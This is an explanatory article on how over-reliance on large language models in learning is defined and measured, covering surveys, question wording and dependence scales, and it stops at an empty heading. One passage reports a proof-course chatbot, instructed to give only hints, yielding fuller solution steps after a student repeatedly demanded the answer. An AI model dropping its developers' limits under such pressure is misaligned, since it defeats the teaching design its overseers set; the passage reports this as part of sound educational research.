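# Over-reliance on large language models in everyday learning: how it is measured and what is known of its effects on critical thinking

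## What over-reliance means and how it might weaken thinking

Over-reliance on a large language model (LLM) means relying on it when its output is wrong, or when the point of the exercise was to do the work oneself. An LLM, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program trained on a very large body of text so that it can answer questions in ordinary language and write explanations, essays or code. Students and adult learners have taken up these tools quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people fear that relying on them weakens independent reasoning, the inclination to check, and memory for what one has studied. Research on these effects draws on two older literatures, one on how people respond to automated advice and one on how people learn. The two define "over-reliance" somewhat differently, which causes a good deal of confusion.

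A search engine leaves the learner to compare several sources and draw a conclusion from them. Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci point out in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) that an LLM can act more like a personal tutor. It explains a concept, adapts to what the learner already knows and answers follow-up questions. It can also do the whole task for the learner, which a human tutor would normally refuse to do.

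"Everyday learning" covers schoolwork, study that people choose for themselves, learning at work and looking things up. Terzimehić and colleagues surveyed 776 people online in February 2025 and found that 88% already used LLMs for learning of this kind. The type of learning matters when judging harm, because a pupil revising for an exam needs to remember the material, while a parent trying to understand a blood-test result may not.

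### Use, trust, reliance and dependence

Suppose a gym measures the resting pulse of ten people before and after a six-week programme, and the average falls by 3 beats a minute. A student in a statistics course has to work out whether the fall is more than chance. Because both sets of readings come from the same people, the right method is a paired t-test, which looks at each person's own change. If those changes have a standard deviation of 4, the test statistic is 3 / (4/√10) ≈ 2.37, which exceeds the usual 5% threshold of 2.26. If the student instead treats the readings as two unrelated groups, each with a standard deviation of 10, she gets 3 / √(100/10 + 100/10) ≈ 0.67, well below the threshold of 2.10, and concludes that the programme had no detectable effect. The arithmetic is easy, and the exercise is meant to teach students how to choose the right test.

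Use means how often, how long or for which tasks a person turns to an LLM. A student might open one three evenings a week for her statistics homework, but that alone doesn't show whether it helps or harms her. Use also no longer distinguishes students very well. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) cites annual British surveys in which the share of undergraduates using AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026.

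*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. The student trusts the LLM if she believes it will get her statistics right. Reliance is behavior, such as writing down the test the LLM recommends or letting it do the calculation.

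Trust predicts reliance, but a person can have either without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, write that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A student with an exercise due at midnight may copy an LLM's answer she only half believes, while a classmate who trusts the LLM completely may do the exercise by hand because she has an exam in two weeks. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what learners do.

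Dependence is a lasting state in which a person feels unable or unwilling to manage without the tool. The student is dependent if she no longer starts a statistics exercise unless the LLM is available. Authors disagree about what else the term covers, so the same person could count as dependent in one study and as an ordinary user in another. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, a survey of 119 software professionals by de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), uses "dependence" in a mild sense, for building a tool into one's routine because it is useful, and reserves "addiction" for compulsive use and loss of control. Some questionnaire scales count emotional dependence and loss of control as part of dependence. Hossain and Nawmi describe one of these, the AIDep-22, and argue that a student can hand over all her writing without any such emotional tie.

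Ibrahim and colleagues stress that dependence and over-reliance can also occur separately. They treat over-reliance as a failure of judgement on a particular occasion and "overdependence" as a pattern over time. A student who accepts one wrong answer is not necessarily dependent on LLMs, and a student who depends heavily on an accurate LLM might never accept a wrong answer.

### Two standards for excessive reliance

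Researchers who study automated advice judge reliance case by case. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) applies these definitions to students with little change. Participants in these experiments typically answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Without the first answer, researchers could not tell whether a participant followed the advice or had already reached the same conclusion. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential procedure like this.

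Suppose a student works through twenty statistics exercises. She would get twelve right alone, and the LLM gets sixteen right. If she accepts every answer from the LLM, her score improves from twelve to sixteen, but she also over-relies on it in all four exercises it gets wrong. Her 100% rate of agreement with the LLM measures neither the improvement nor the over-reliance.

Suppose instead that the LLM is right. It names the paired test, computes 2.37 and adds a clear interpretation, and the student hands this in. Her reliance was entirely appropriate by the wrong-answer standard, but she has had no practice in choosing a test. This is the case that worries teachers, and it needs a different standard, the skipped-practice standard, under which a learner over-relies if she skips work that would have taught her something, even when the output is right. The definition that Ibrahim and colleagues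 use covers both standards, since it counts as over-reliance either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system where delegation is undesirable. The newsletter aiX Weekly (2026) calls the result "unproductive success", meaning high short-term performance without lasting understanding, and its editor notes that AI is only one possible cause.

Over-reliance is harder to measure when it means skipping practice than when it means accepting wrong advice. An experimenter can plant errors in an LLM's advice and count how many a participant accepts, but the student got a correct test from the LLM, so there is no error to count. Whether she should have delegated the choice depends on what the task was for. A hospital analyst who gets the same test from the same LLM has done her job, and even the student could have handed over the square root without harm. If the student has lost anything, it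 shows only later, when she has to choose a test without help. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) adds that a person who is still learning may have no initial answer to compare with the advice. Over-reliance is even harder to measure in essay writing. Hossain and Nawmi argue that a student who writes with an LLM meets no single recommendation to accept or reject, and that nothing marks the resulting text as correct. Researchers have responded by asking learners how they work, using reliance scales, or by testing them after taking the AI away.

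The two cases also differ in intention. Ibrahim and colleagues report that definitions across disciplines treat over-reliance as typically unintentional and the result of misplaced trust. That fits the student who accepts the wrong test, but it fits poorly with a student who knows what she is skipping and is right to trust the LLM.

Judging over-reliance by whether students accept wrong answers becomes less useful for ordinary coursework as models improve, because there are fewer errors to accept. AI can complete "almost" all written assignments for MIT undergraduates, according to a university committee's report covered by Spitalniak (2026). AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can now complete the coursework of a whole online course. An agent called Einstein completed all eight modules and seven quizzes of an online statistics course in under an hour, with a perfect score,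 according to education blogger Jacobs's summary of an article by Lila Shroff for The Atlantic (2026).

### What critical thinking is

The most widely used definition of critical thinking comes from a Delphi study that Peter Facione ran at the request of an American Philosophical Association committee. In the study, 46 experts exchanged views in rounds until they reached a consensus. Facione's report, *Critical Thinking* (1990), defines critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference. The thinker must also be able to explain what the judgement rests on, such as its evidence, concepts, methods and context.

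The statistics exercise requires most of this. The student has to interpret the question, notice that the same ten people appear twice, evaluate whether a proposed test suits such data, draw the conclusion and give her reasons. "Self-regulatory" means she also monitors and corrects her own reasoning. If the LLM does the exercise, only evaluation is left for her to do, and she may skip that too.

Facione's report distinguishes skill, which is how well a person can analyse and evaluate, from disposition, which is how inclined they are to do so. NCIEA (2021), an American centre for educational assessment, gives the example of someone who can judge whether information is true but does not bother. Its list of dispositions includes open-mindedness, inquisitiveness and a tendency to seek reasons. Theorists have often assumed that skill and disposition rise together, which would mean that teaching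 the skill is enough. Facione's *The Disposition Toward Critical Thinking* presents that assumption as a hypothesis that needs evidence.

The distinction between skill and disposition matters for claims about LLMs because researchers usually measure skill with a test and disposition with a questionnaire. Choudhuri and colleagues, for instance, measure critical thinking by asking students about their openness to other views and their scepticism towards claims, which are both dispositions. A student with low scores might have lost the habit of questioning but kept the ability.

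Critical thinking also depends on knowing the subject. *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Nature*, cites the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner, who holds that critical thinking makes sense only within a particular discipline. A neurologist is not necessarily good at heart cases. Similarly, a student who has never learned what paired data are cannot tell when an LLM has chosen the wrong statistical test for them, however sceptical she is. Students who lose knowledge of a subject can therefore also become worse at judging claims about it.

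### How routine use might do harm

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an external aid. People did this with shopping lists, calculators and satellite navigation long before LLMs. Choudhuri and colleagues explain its appeal with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking, which people avoid whenever a plausible answer is at hand. One offloaded exercise probably matters little, but they worry about repetition, because turning to the LLM can itself become the fast, automatic response to any difficult problem. The student's disposition would presumably suffer first, as she stopped finding hard exercises worth the effort, and her skill would decline, or fail to develop, after enough missed practice.

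Automation bias is the tendency to accept output from a seemingly competent system with little scrutiny, even when it conflicts with what one knows. It requires no loss of ability. A student who understands paired data may still accept the wrong statistical test because the LLM's last fifteen answers were good. Ibrahim and colleagues note that LLMs make this mistake easy because they present fabrications as fluently and confidently as facts and tend to agree with the user. The bias may also reinforce itself. A learner who does not check finds no errors, so she keeps overestimating the LLM's accuracy and sees even less reason to check.

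Desirable difficulties are conditions that make study slower and less comfortable but help the learning to last. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, whom 张 cites, names self-testing, summarising from memory and spacing out study as examples that usually lead to better memory than passive reading or asking an AI. In the same account, the cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham says that learning is a product of mental processing, which usually takes effort, and that AI removes the effort. A student who tries the wrong t-test and finds out why it was wrong has more to remember than one who reads a correct solution. Reading the solution may feel just as instructive, however. 张 mentions a 2021 study in which people who had searched Google mistook what they found for their own knowledge and overestimated how well they would answer without the internet.

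More accurate LLMs would affect these mechanisms differently. A perfectly accurate LLM would make automation bias harmless, because accepting its output would never be a mistake. But it would not restore the difficulty that LLM use removes from learning, and it might well encourage offloading.

Choudhuri and colleagues argue that trust leads to routine use of AI, which lowers reflection, the need to understand and critical thinking. They distinguish using AI to get past a single hard problem from becoming generally unwilling to think hard about coursework, and note that most earlier research concerns single problems. The weakest part of their argument is the step from isolated episodes to a settled habit. Their own evidence for it is a survey in which 299 students reported both their AI use and their habits of thought, and students who already disliked effort may simply have taken to the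 tools more readily.

### The case for offloading

On the rival view, LLMs do save effort, but learners can put the saved effort into harder thinking. Cognitive load theory, an account of how mental effort limits learning, gives this view some support. It separates extraneous load, the unproductive effort caused by poor presentation, from germane load, the effort that goes into building lasting knowledge. An LLM reduces extraneous load when it clarifies a badly worded question. In the running example, a student who lets it compute both test statistics can spend the evening asking why 2.37 and 0.67 are so far apart, and she will probably learn more from that than from dividing by √10.

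This works only if she spends the evening that way. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) argues that lower extraneous load does not necessarily improve learning, because people often engage less deeply with the content when they use an LLM, and that weaker learners are most likely to take the convenient route. Students can also spend the freed time on something other than learning. IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report, describes American students who have AI do their online coursework and spend the time on their phones and on games.

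Defenders of offloading often point to calculators. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, since calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. But they argue that LLMs are not yet reliable across the things people use them for, and that the abilities at stake, such as critical reasoning and writing, support many others. The second objection seems stronger, because it does not depend on accuracy, while the first weakens as the models improve.

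Educational psychologists call the underlying problem the assistance dilemma. Too little help leaves a learner stuck, and too much replaces the activity she needs in order to learn. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, examined it in a university course on mathematical proof, where reading a plausible proof is very different from constructing one. In their account, whether offloading helps depends on what reasoning the student still does. The developers of the course's chatbot had instructed it to give hints and withhold complete steps. But one student answered its guiding questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", and received a more explicit step each time. A second tool commented only on proofs that students had already written, so they always had to make some attempt before getting help.

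## Asking learners directly: single questions and their answers

The developers of the proof-course chatbot could read what students typed into it, but most people learn with LLMs at home or at work, where no researcher sees the conversation. The most common way to find out about over-reliance is therefore to ask people. Pollsters usually offer one statement, for example that AI harms critical thinking, and count how many people agree. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of people who reported or feared a harm of this kind ranged from 22% to 95%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the pollsters asked and whom they asked about.

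### The Munich survey of everyday learning

Terzimehić and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, recruited people in Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After they dropped 25 respondents who had ticked a learning task but later said they never did it, 776 people remained, with an average age of 32. Fifteen had never used an LLM, 83 used one but not for learning, and 678 learned with one. Only these 678 answered the questions about over-reliance, so the answers exclude anyone who avoided learning with an LLM for fear of becoming lazy, a worry one non-user mentioned.

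To write the questionnaire, the team first reviewed earlier research. In January 2025 they asked ChatGPT to draft questions about who learns with LLMs and how, extended the prompt to topics that earlier studies had neglected, and revised the questions over several rounds with pilot tests. Drafting with an LLM is not a serious flaw, since people have to check the questions either way. A bigger weakness is that the team cites a 2023 article on the website Modern Diplomacy, rather than an existing scale, as the source of the over-reliance questions. The team suggests that future studies use cognitive interviews, in which respondents explain how they understood each question.

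The learners rated eight statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A notable share disagreed that LLMs hinder independent problem-solving, and most disagreed that LLMs weaken critical thinking. Opinion was mixed on whether LLMs reduce social contact. Most found the content helpful but agreed that misinformation remains a problem and that they have to check facts. The team concludes that its respondents do not see themselves as overly reliant.

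That conclusion is based on answers to single statements. The team reports no Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, for the eight statements. They report one for a scale of interest in technology, but it is 0.71 in their text and 0.90 in their appendix. An alpha for all eight statements would mean little, because helpfulness and social contact are different subjects. But an alpha for the statements on problem-solving and critical thinking would show whether the people who rejected one also rejected the other, as they should if both answers reflect the same opinion of their own reliance.

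The team also sorted the 678 learners with latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, using only their answers about devices, settings and tasks. Four groups of nearly equal size fitted best. "Structured Knowledge Builders" mostly study at university, on laptops, and 77% of them have LLMs summarise material. "Self-Guided Explorers" look things up on their phones for hobbies and practical skills. "Analytical Problem Solvers" use LLMs on desktop computers to solve problems. "Adaptive Power Users" use LLMs for nearly everything, and 87% of them ask for explanations of concepts. Belonging to any of these groups doesn't show over-reliance, because asking for an explanation can be good study or a way of avoiding study.

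Concern about over-reliance differed slightly between the types. Each extra point of concern was associated with about 21% lower odds of being a Self-Guided Explorer rather than a Power User (e^−0.24 ≈ 0.79). This may be because someone who looks up how to mend a bicycle has less to lose by forgetting it than a student with an exam. However, the team does not say which statements make up this measure of concern, and their model predicts learners' types only modestly well.

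People also struggle to report plain facts about themselves. Learners in the survey reported spending an average of 47 minutes a week learning with LLMs. But when asked about an ordinary weekday, 141 of them chose 30 to 60 minutes, 104 chose one to two hours and 77 chose more than two hours. Even if each of these people spent only the minimum for their answer and everyone else spent no time, the average over five weekdays would be 145 minutes. The two results cannot both describe weekly learning time, and the answers don't show which is closer.

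Of the 678 learners, 88% thought LLMs had improved their learning or productivity, most of them "somewhat". The question combines learning and productivity, which the skipped-practice standard separates. The statistics student who lets an LLM choose her test finishes sooner but may learn nothing, and she could still truthfully answer "somewhat".

### Harm to oneself and harm to students in general

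The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, surveys a panel of school and college students aged 12 to 29. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports the results of its December 2025 survey. According to RAND's press release, which eSchool News reprinted as *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026), 67% of students said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% earlier in the year. Over roughly the same period, the share who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December.

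RAND's findings only appear to contradict those from the Munich learners, because RAND asked about students in general, while Terzimehić and colleagues asked learners about themselves. News reports blur this distinction. MeriTalk's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules*, which gives the sample as 1,214, reports that students say more AI use "harms critical thinking skills". Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, writes that they worry it is "eroding their critical thinking skills". The added "their" makes an opinion about students in general read as one about the respondents' own skills.

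In 1983, W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, the tendency to expect media to influence other people more than oneself. Terzimehić and colleagues offer it as one explanation for their results, and cite a survey of 816 researchers who were more concerned about other people's use of LLMs than about their own. They also suggest that learners may feel in control because they chose the tool themselves, and that less skilled learners may overestimate how well they use it. Their own survey cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

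Other polls found similar results. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), a press release from an American charity that advises families, reports that 38% of teenage users say they have fewer ideas of their own when AI is available and 39% feel they miss out on learning. In a survey covered by The College Fix, an American news site, 22% of students said that working without AI had become harder for them. Teachers, who are judging their students rather than themselves, are far more worried. The College Fix's *95% of faculty worry students will rely on AI* covers a poll of 1,057 American academics by Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities, in which 95% feared over-reliance and 90% expected weaker critical thinking.

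These figures come from different people answering different questions, so they cannot measure the third-person effect. Measuring it would require asking each student about both their own thinking and other students'. If 65% agreed that AI weakens other students' thinking and 35% that it weakens their own, the 30-point gap could not be due to differences in date, country or topic. The gap would still not show which answer is closer to the truth. Students know their own habits better than anyone else's, but most of them cannot be less affected than the typical student.

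RAND also found that 78% of students who do not use AI said it harms critical thinking, against 60% of users. Non-users can't have been thinking of their own experience with AI, and some presumably avoid it because they believe it does harm. Users have a reason to play the harm down. Prothero reports that students used AI more heavily for schoolwork if they were not worried about their thinking and their school allowed it, but we can't tell from this whether the worry or the lighter use came first.

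Users are less worried than non-users, so the spread of AI alone should have lowered overall concern. If 14% of students became users and took on users' opinions, the total would fall by about 2.5 points (0.14 × 18). It rose by 13 points, from 54% to 67%, so opinion must have changed within at least one of the groups. The change was largest among the youngest students. Prothero reports that concern among middle-school pupils rose from 48% in February to 68% in December, while their use of AI for homework rose from 30% to 46%. They may have noticed something in their own work, or they may have heard more adults say that AI is bad for thinking. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs the panel, told Prothero that students' belief in the harm does not prove that it exists.

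### Wording and answer options

Polls on over-reliance also cover different harms. A student who says AI harms critical thinking is making a claim about a skill, while one who finds it harder to work without AI is describing something closer to dependence. The second answer is not clear evidence either, because the student has to remember how hard work was before using AI, and second-year work is harder than first-year work with or without it. "Harder" could also mean slower, duller or impossible.

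Survey questions that ask whether AI "could" cause harm draw more agreement than those that ask whether it "would", because almost anything could happen. *Teachers Worry AI Will Impede Students' Critical Thinking Skills* (Klein, 2025) reports surveys by the College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance exam. In them, 87% of principals said that AI could make students less likely to develop critical thinking skills. In RAND's surveys that year, only 22% of school district leaders agreed that greater use of AI would harm those skills, although 61% of parents did. The 65-point gap between principals and district leaders seems too large to be explained by principals seeing more of classrooms. Among the students the College Board surveyed, 52% were concerned that they could become overly reliant on AI, but this concern is about the future and is little evidence of how they work now.

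St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) asked instead how much AI was helping students to think more critically. Only 12% of its 529 respondents answered "very much" or "quite a bit", and 46% answered "not at all". The scale had no option for harm, so students who thought AI had damaged their critical thinking had to give the same answer as those who thought it had no effect. So did any of the 28% who had never used AI, if they answered the question.

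People also tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It inflates agreement with both "AI harms thinking" and "AI improves thinking". A pollster can check for it by giving each version to a random half of the sample. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) comes close to such a check, since it showed both versions to the same British undergraduates. Asked what makes them more likely to use AI, 19% ticked "I learn more if I use AI than if I don't". Asked what makes them less likely to, 20% ticked the opposite. At least 61% ticked neither, but students could tick any number of reasons from each list, so an unticked box does not mean disagreement.

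Stephenson and Armstrong also asked the 1,054 students whether generative AI had changed their "student experience". Of these, 49% said it had become better, 16% said worse, and 35% said it was not significantly different. The phrase is broad, and the students' explanations varied widely. Those who found it better mentioned understanding concepts, but also finishing early and seeing friends. Those who found it worse mentioned harder exams, loneliness and the fear of being falsely accused of cheating, and one wrote "I'm not using my brain at all." Another student said that AI summaries and drafts left time for critical analysis. Under Stephenson and Armstrong's online summary, *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), a reader reported showing both comments to a colleague, who thought the enthusiastic one "just sounds like a fancy version of" the other.

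Poll results also depend on how pollsters group the answers. Studiosity's *2026 Global Student Wellbeing Report* (2026), a poll of 10,330 students in many countries for a company that sells study help, found that 81% have used AI for study but only 41% are highly confident that they learn when they do, which it calls a "learning confidence gap". The remaining 59% must include people who are fairly confident. Common Sense Media describes nearly two-thirds of teenage AI users as offloading critical thinking because 63% get an answer to their schoolwork from AI. That figure includes pupils who said they improve the answer with what they know, which may take considerable thought.

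Even rates of use depend on definitions. The 95% of British undergraduates who now use AI include anyone who has used Google Translate or automatic captions on YouTube, for any purpose. Only 56% had generated text with a tool such as ChatGPT. A more informative figure is the 94% who had used generative AI to help with assessed work. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) put that share at 53% in 2024. At St. Olaf, by contrast, 13% of students use AI often or very often. Young people commonly use AI for schoolwork in all these polls, but the rate depends on whether a single use counts.

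Sampling error explains much less. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, far too small to account for the difference between 22% and 67%. Bias in who answers is harder to rule out. Only 34% of the students St. Olaf invited took part, and Terzimehić and colleagues warn that their English-speaking Prolific users may be unusually comfortable with technology. Their survey is also nearly two years old, and its answers about misinformation reflect the models of early 2025.

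### Whether people answer honestly

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Most students dislike admitting that they can't do their homework alone, and the admission may also seem risky, since 42% of Stephenson and Armstrong's undergraduates named fear of being accused of cheating as a reason to use AI less. These pressures lower reported reliance. Social desirability can also raise reported concern, because worrying about critical thinking sounds responsible. A student might well overstate the danger to students and understate her own reliance in the same questionnaire.

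Anonymity helps learners answer candidly. O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, surveyed first-year physics students at Virginia Tech before and after a lesson on LLMs. They told the students that the survey was anonymous, and everyone connected with the research or the grading left the room. Before the lesson, 58% of 53 students agreed that getting help from an LLM can leave them with a false sense of confidence about their understanding, and afterwards 88% of 42 did.

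Anonymity does not remove the wish to give the expected answer. The lesson lasted two and a half hours and included research on how LLMs affect learning, so students knew what their teachers thought by the time they answered again. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not match each student's two answers. Eleven fewer people answered the second time, which may explain some of the change.

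The students had also seen some direct evidence in an exercise during the lesson. They used an LLM to solve a problem about the Doppler effect, the change in pitch when a listener or a source of sound moves. Nearly all got it right, and most then rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10, but most got a second problem wrong when they had to solve it without the LLM. The exercise can't show that the LLM caused the mistakes, because the second problem had a moving source instead of a moving listener, which calls for a different formula, and no comparison group learned from a textbook or a teacher. But the students' ratings were a poor guide to what they could do, and students who overrate themselves in good faith will also do so on an anonymous form.

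Survey researchers can measure embarrassing behaviour with a list experiment, which lets respondents avoid admitting to any specific act. They give half the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I studied at the weekend", and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I handed in an answer from an LLM that I did not understand". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of the second group must have counted the fifth statement. This estimate is imprecise. If answers typically differ from their group's average by one statement, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, four times that of a direct question.

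### Rewriting a weak question

O'Brien and colleagues included a statement that begins "If I over-rely on LLMs in completing my coursework" and goes on to say that the student may become dependent on them in the future. The statement is a usable, if lenient, measure of students' beliefs about risk, but it fails as a measure of dependence because a student who has never opened an LLM can strongly agree with it. It is also close to true by definition, since most people would see over-relying on something as a step towards depending on it.

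Without the condition and the future tense, the statement becomes "I am dependent on LLMs for my coursework", which at least describes the student's present situation. But she has to decide what "dependent" means, and researchers disagree about whether it includes distress or just means a useful routine. The word is also unflattering, so students may deny that it applies to them.

The next step is to replace the label with something the learner does. Schwartz, in her interview with Prothero, worries most about what she calls first-draft thinking, when a student faces a blank page and has to find the first step herself. That suggests the statement "I ask an LLM before I have tried a problem myself", which is better than the label and matches the skipped-practice standard. But agreement with it mixes up how often a learner does this with how strongly she feels about it. A learner who does it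 on half her problems might tick "somewhat agree", "neither" or "somewhat disagree".

A count over a fixed period solves this: "In the past seven days, on how many of your homework problems did you ask an LLM before trying the problem yourself?" The options could be none, fewer than half, about half, more than half, and all. There should also be an option for "I had no homework problems", because without it a student on holiday would answer "none" and appear not to rely on LLMs. The question should also define "trying", for example as writing down at least one step. If some of the homework was not meant as practice, the question should name the exercises that were.

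A neutral opening makes the honest answer easier to give. The finished question might read:

> Some students try a problem first, and others start by asking an LLM. For how many of the practice problems your course set in the past seven days did you ask an LLM before writing down a step of your own?

Before using the question, the researcher should try it on a few students and ask each what they counted as LLM use. One may leave out the AI summary at the top of a web search, and another may include an answer that a classmate got from an LLM. If several misread the question in ways like these, the researcher has to reword it again.

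The new question measures reliance at one point in the work. Dependence would need a separate question, such as whether the student had put off or abandoned an exercise in the past month because no LLM was available. Researchers who want a single score for reliance or dependence combine several such questions into a scale.

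## Turning questionnaire items into a scale of reliance or dependence

Combining several ratings into one score helps because any single answer contains error. A student may misread one question, or remember last night's exercise and forget the rest of the week. She is unlikely to make the same mistake on every question, so some of the errors cancel when a researcher averages her answers. Several questions can also cover different kinds of reliance. For example, a student who always tries a problem before asking an LLM may still accept whatever it tells her.

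Researchers usually start a scale by defining the construct, the quality they want to measure, and writing more items than they need. Experts review the items, a small group tries them out, and several hundred people then complete the questionnaire. The researchers use the answers to work out which items belong together, how consistent the scores are and whether it makes sense to compare groups. Since 2025 several teams have done this for generative AI, which includes LLMs. Their scales differ most in the construct they measure.

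### Choosing the construct

Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, aimed to measure reliance as behaviour. They surveyed students at a university in Singapore about their use of AI in group problem-solving and named four patterns they found in the answers. Reflective use includes revising prompts and reading the output critically. Cautious use means noticing the AI's errors and reacting to them. Thoughtless use means pasting in the task and adopting the output more or less unchanged. Collaborative use means relying on AI through one's classmates. In a summary of the work, they add that these behaviours depend on context and that technical tasks such as coding may produce quite different ones.

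Hossain and Nawmi instead defined four types of reliance in essay writing before they wrote any items. The types differ in how much of the thinking the writer keeps and how much of the writing she hands over. A strategic writer plans her use of AI and checks what it produces. An instrumental writer hands over limited jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence. A dialogic writer develops ideas in conversation with the AI. A dependent writer hands over most of the work and accepts the result. The Generative AI Reliance Types Scale (GenAI-RTS) has 20 items for these types.

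The AIDep-22 is a broader scale that measures AI dependence, which Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) define in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* as a persistent pattern of excessive reliance on AI for academic purposes. They divide it into emotional dependence (needing AI to feel calm), functional dependence (being unable to finish work without it), cognitive dependence (leaving the thinking to it) and loss of control.

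Goh, Hartanto and Majeed's Generative AI Dependency Scale (2025) is closer to a clinical questionnaire. Its 11 items cover cognitive distress, negative consequences and withdrawal reactions. One item describes becoming frustrated or irritable when generative AI is unavailable. Liu and Liu (2026) gave a Chinese version to 1,869 students in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency*.

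Media system dependency theory, which dates from the 1970s, holds that people depend on a medium to the extent that they need its information to reach their goals. Dependency in this sense is not an illness; most people depend on the weather forecast, for example. Jia, Pan and Neary (2025) used this theory in *Effect of GenAI Dependency on University Students' Academic Achievement* to write a 12-item scale with affective, behavioural and cognitive parts.

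| Scale | Construct | Example of content | Who answered | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Reliance in problem-solving | Adopting AI output without major changes | Students at one university in Singapore, in samples of 800, 730 and 1,173 | Alpha 0.84; partial check against chat histories |
| GenAI-RTS (Hossain and Nawmi) | Types of reliance in essay writing | Rarely questioning the accuracy of AI suggestions | 382 undergraduates at one American university | Five factors, CFI 0.92; 14 interviews; comparison across groups |
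| AIDep-22 (Wu and colleagues) | Excessive academic reliance, including emotion and loss of control | Being unable to manage complex tasks without AI | Two samples of 400 at one Chinese university | Four factors, CFI 0.99; alpha 0.87 |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale (used by Liu and Liu) | Addiction-like symptoms | Irritability when AI is unavailable | 1,869 students in one Chinese city | CFI 0.996; alpha 0.79 to 0.82 for the three parts |
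| Media dependency scale (Jia and colleagues) | Affective, behavioural and cognitive dependency | Preferring AI even for tasks one could do alone | 418 students in one Chinese province | CFI 0.92; alpha 0.91 |

Alpha and CFI, the comparative fit index, both usually run from 0 to 1, and higher values are better.

The names of the scales don't reliably show these differences, so anyone choosing a scale has to read its items. *Development and Validation of ChatGPT Reliance Scale*, for instance, describes reliance as "a degree of dependence", so a student with a high score on its scale might simply use ChatGPT for a lot of her work, or she might feel unable to manage without it.

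### Writing and pruning the items

Wu and colleagues began with 26 items. They adapted those on emotion and loss of control from questionnaires about mobile phone addiction, essentially replacing the phone with AI in academic work. They based the functional items on questionnaires about why people adopt new technology, which measure how useful people find a tool. A student who says she relies on AI's functions to learn more efficiently therefore scores higher on dependence, although she may only mean that the tool works well.

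Some items also combine several claims. One says that the student delegates almost all her academic tasks to AI because it does them faster and better than she does, so a student who delegates everything out of boredom can't answer it accurately. Wu and colleagues mixed pleasant statements, such as feeling supported by AI, with unpleasant ones, such as feeling anxious without it, to try to reduce the effect of people agreeing with everything. But agreement with either kind raises the score, so a person who ticks "strongly agree" throughout still gets the maximum. To counter this tendency, a scale needs some items where agreement lowers the score.

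Experts then judge whether the items match the definition. Wu and colleagues asked five academics to rate each item's relevance from 1 to 4. An item's content validity index is the share of experts who rate it 3 or 4. Wu and colleagues considered rewording or removing items with an index below 0.8, meaning those that at least two of the five experts rated 1 or 2. They removed four items, mostly for repeating others. Two of the experts specialised in technology addiction, so the panel was unlikely to object to modelling reliance on AI as an addiction. Hossain and Nawmi had three colleagues review 25 items and dropped five, without calculating an index.

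A pilot shows whether ordinary respondents understand the questions. Jia and colleagues cut 20 items to 16 after expert review, interviewed 30 students about the wording, and then gave the questionnaire to 150 more. They removed another four items whose item-total correlation, a measure of how closely answers to one item follow the score on the scale, was below 0.40. Removing such items makes a scale more consistent, but it can also narrow what the scale measures. If most items are about convenience and one is about never checking facts, the item on checking may be removed.

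The answer options need testing as well. Hossain and Nawmi offered seven, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and used Rasch analysis, which estimates how likely people at each level of reliance are to choose each option. For 18 of the 20 items, the options around "slightly disagree" were out of order, so "slightly disagree" was not the most likely answer at any level. Hossain and Nawmi recommend five options for the next version.

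### Factor analysis

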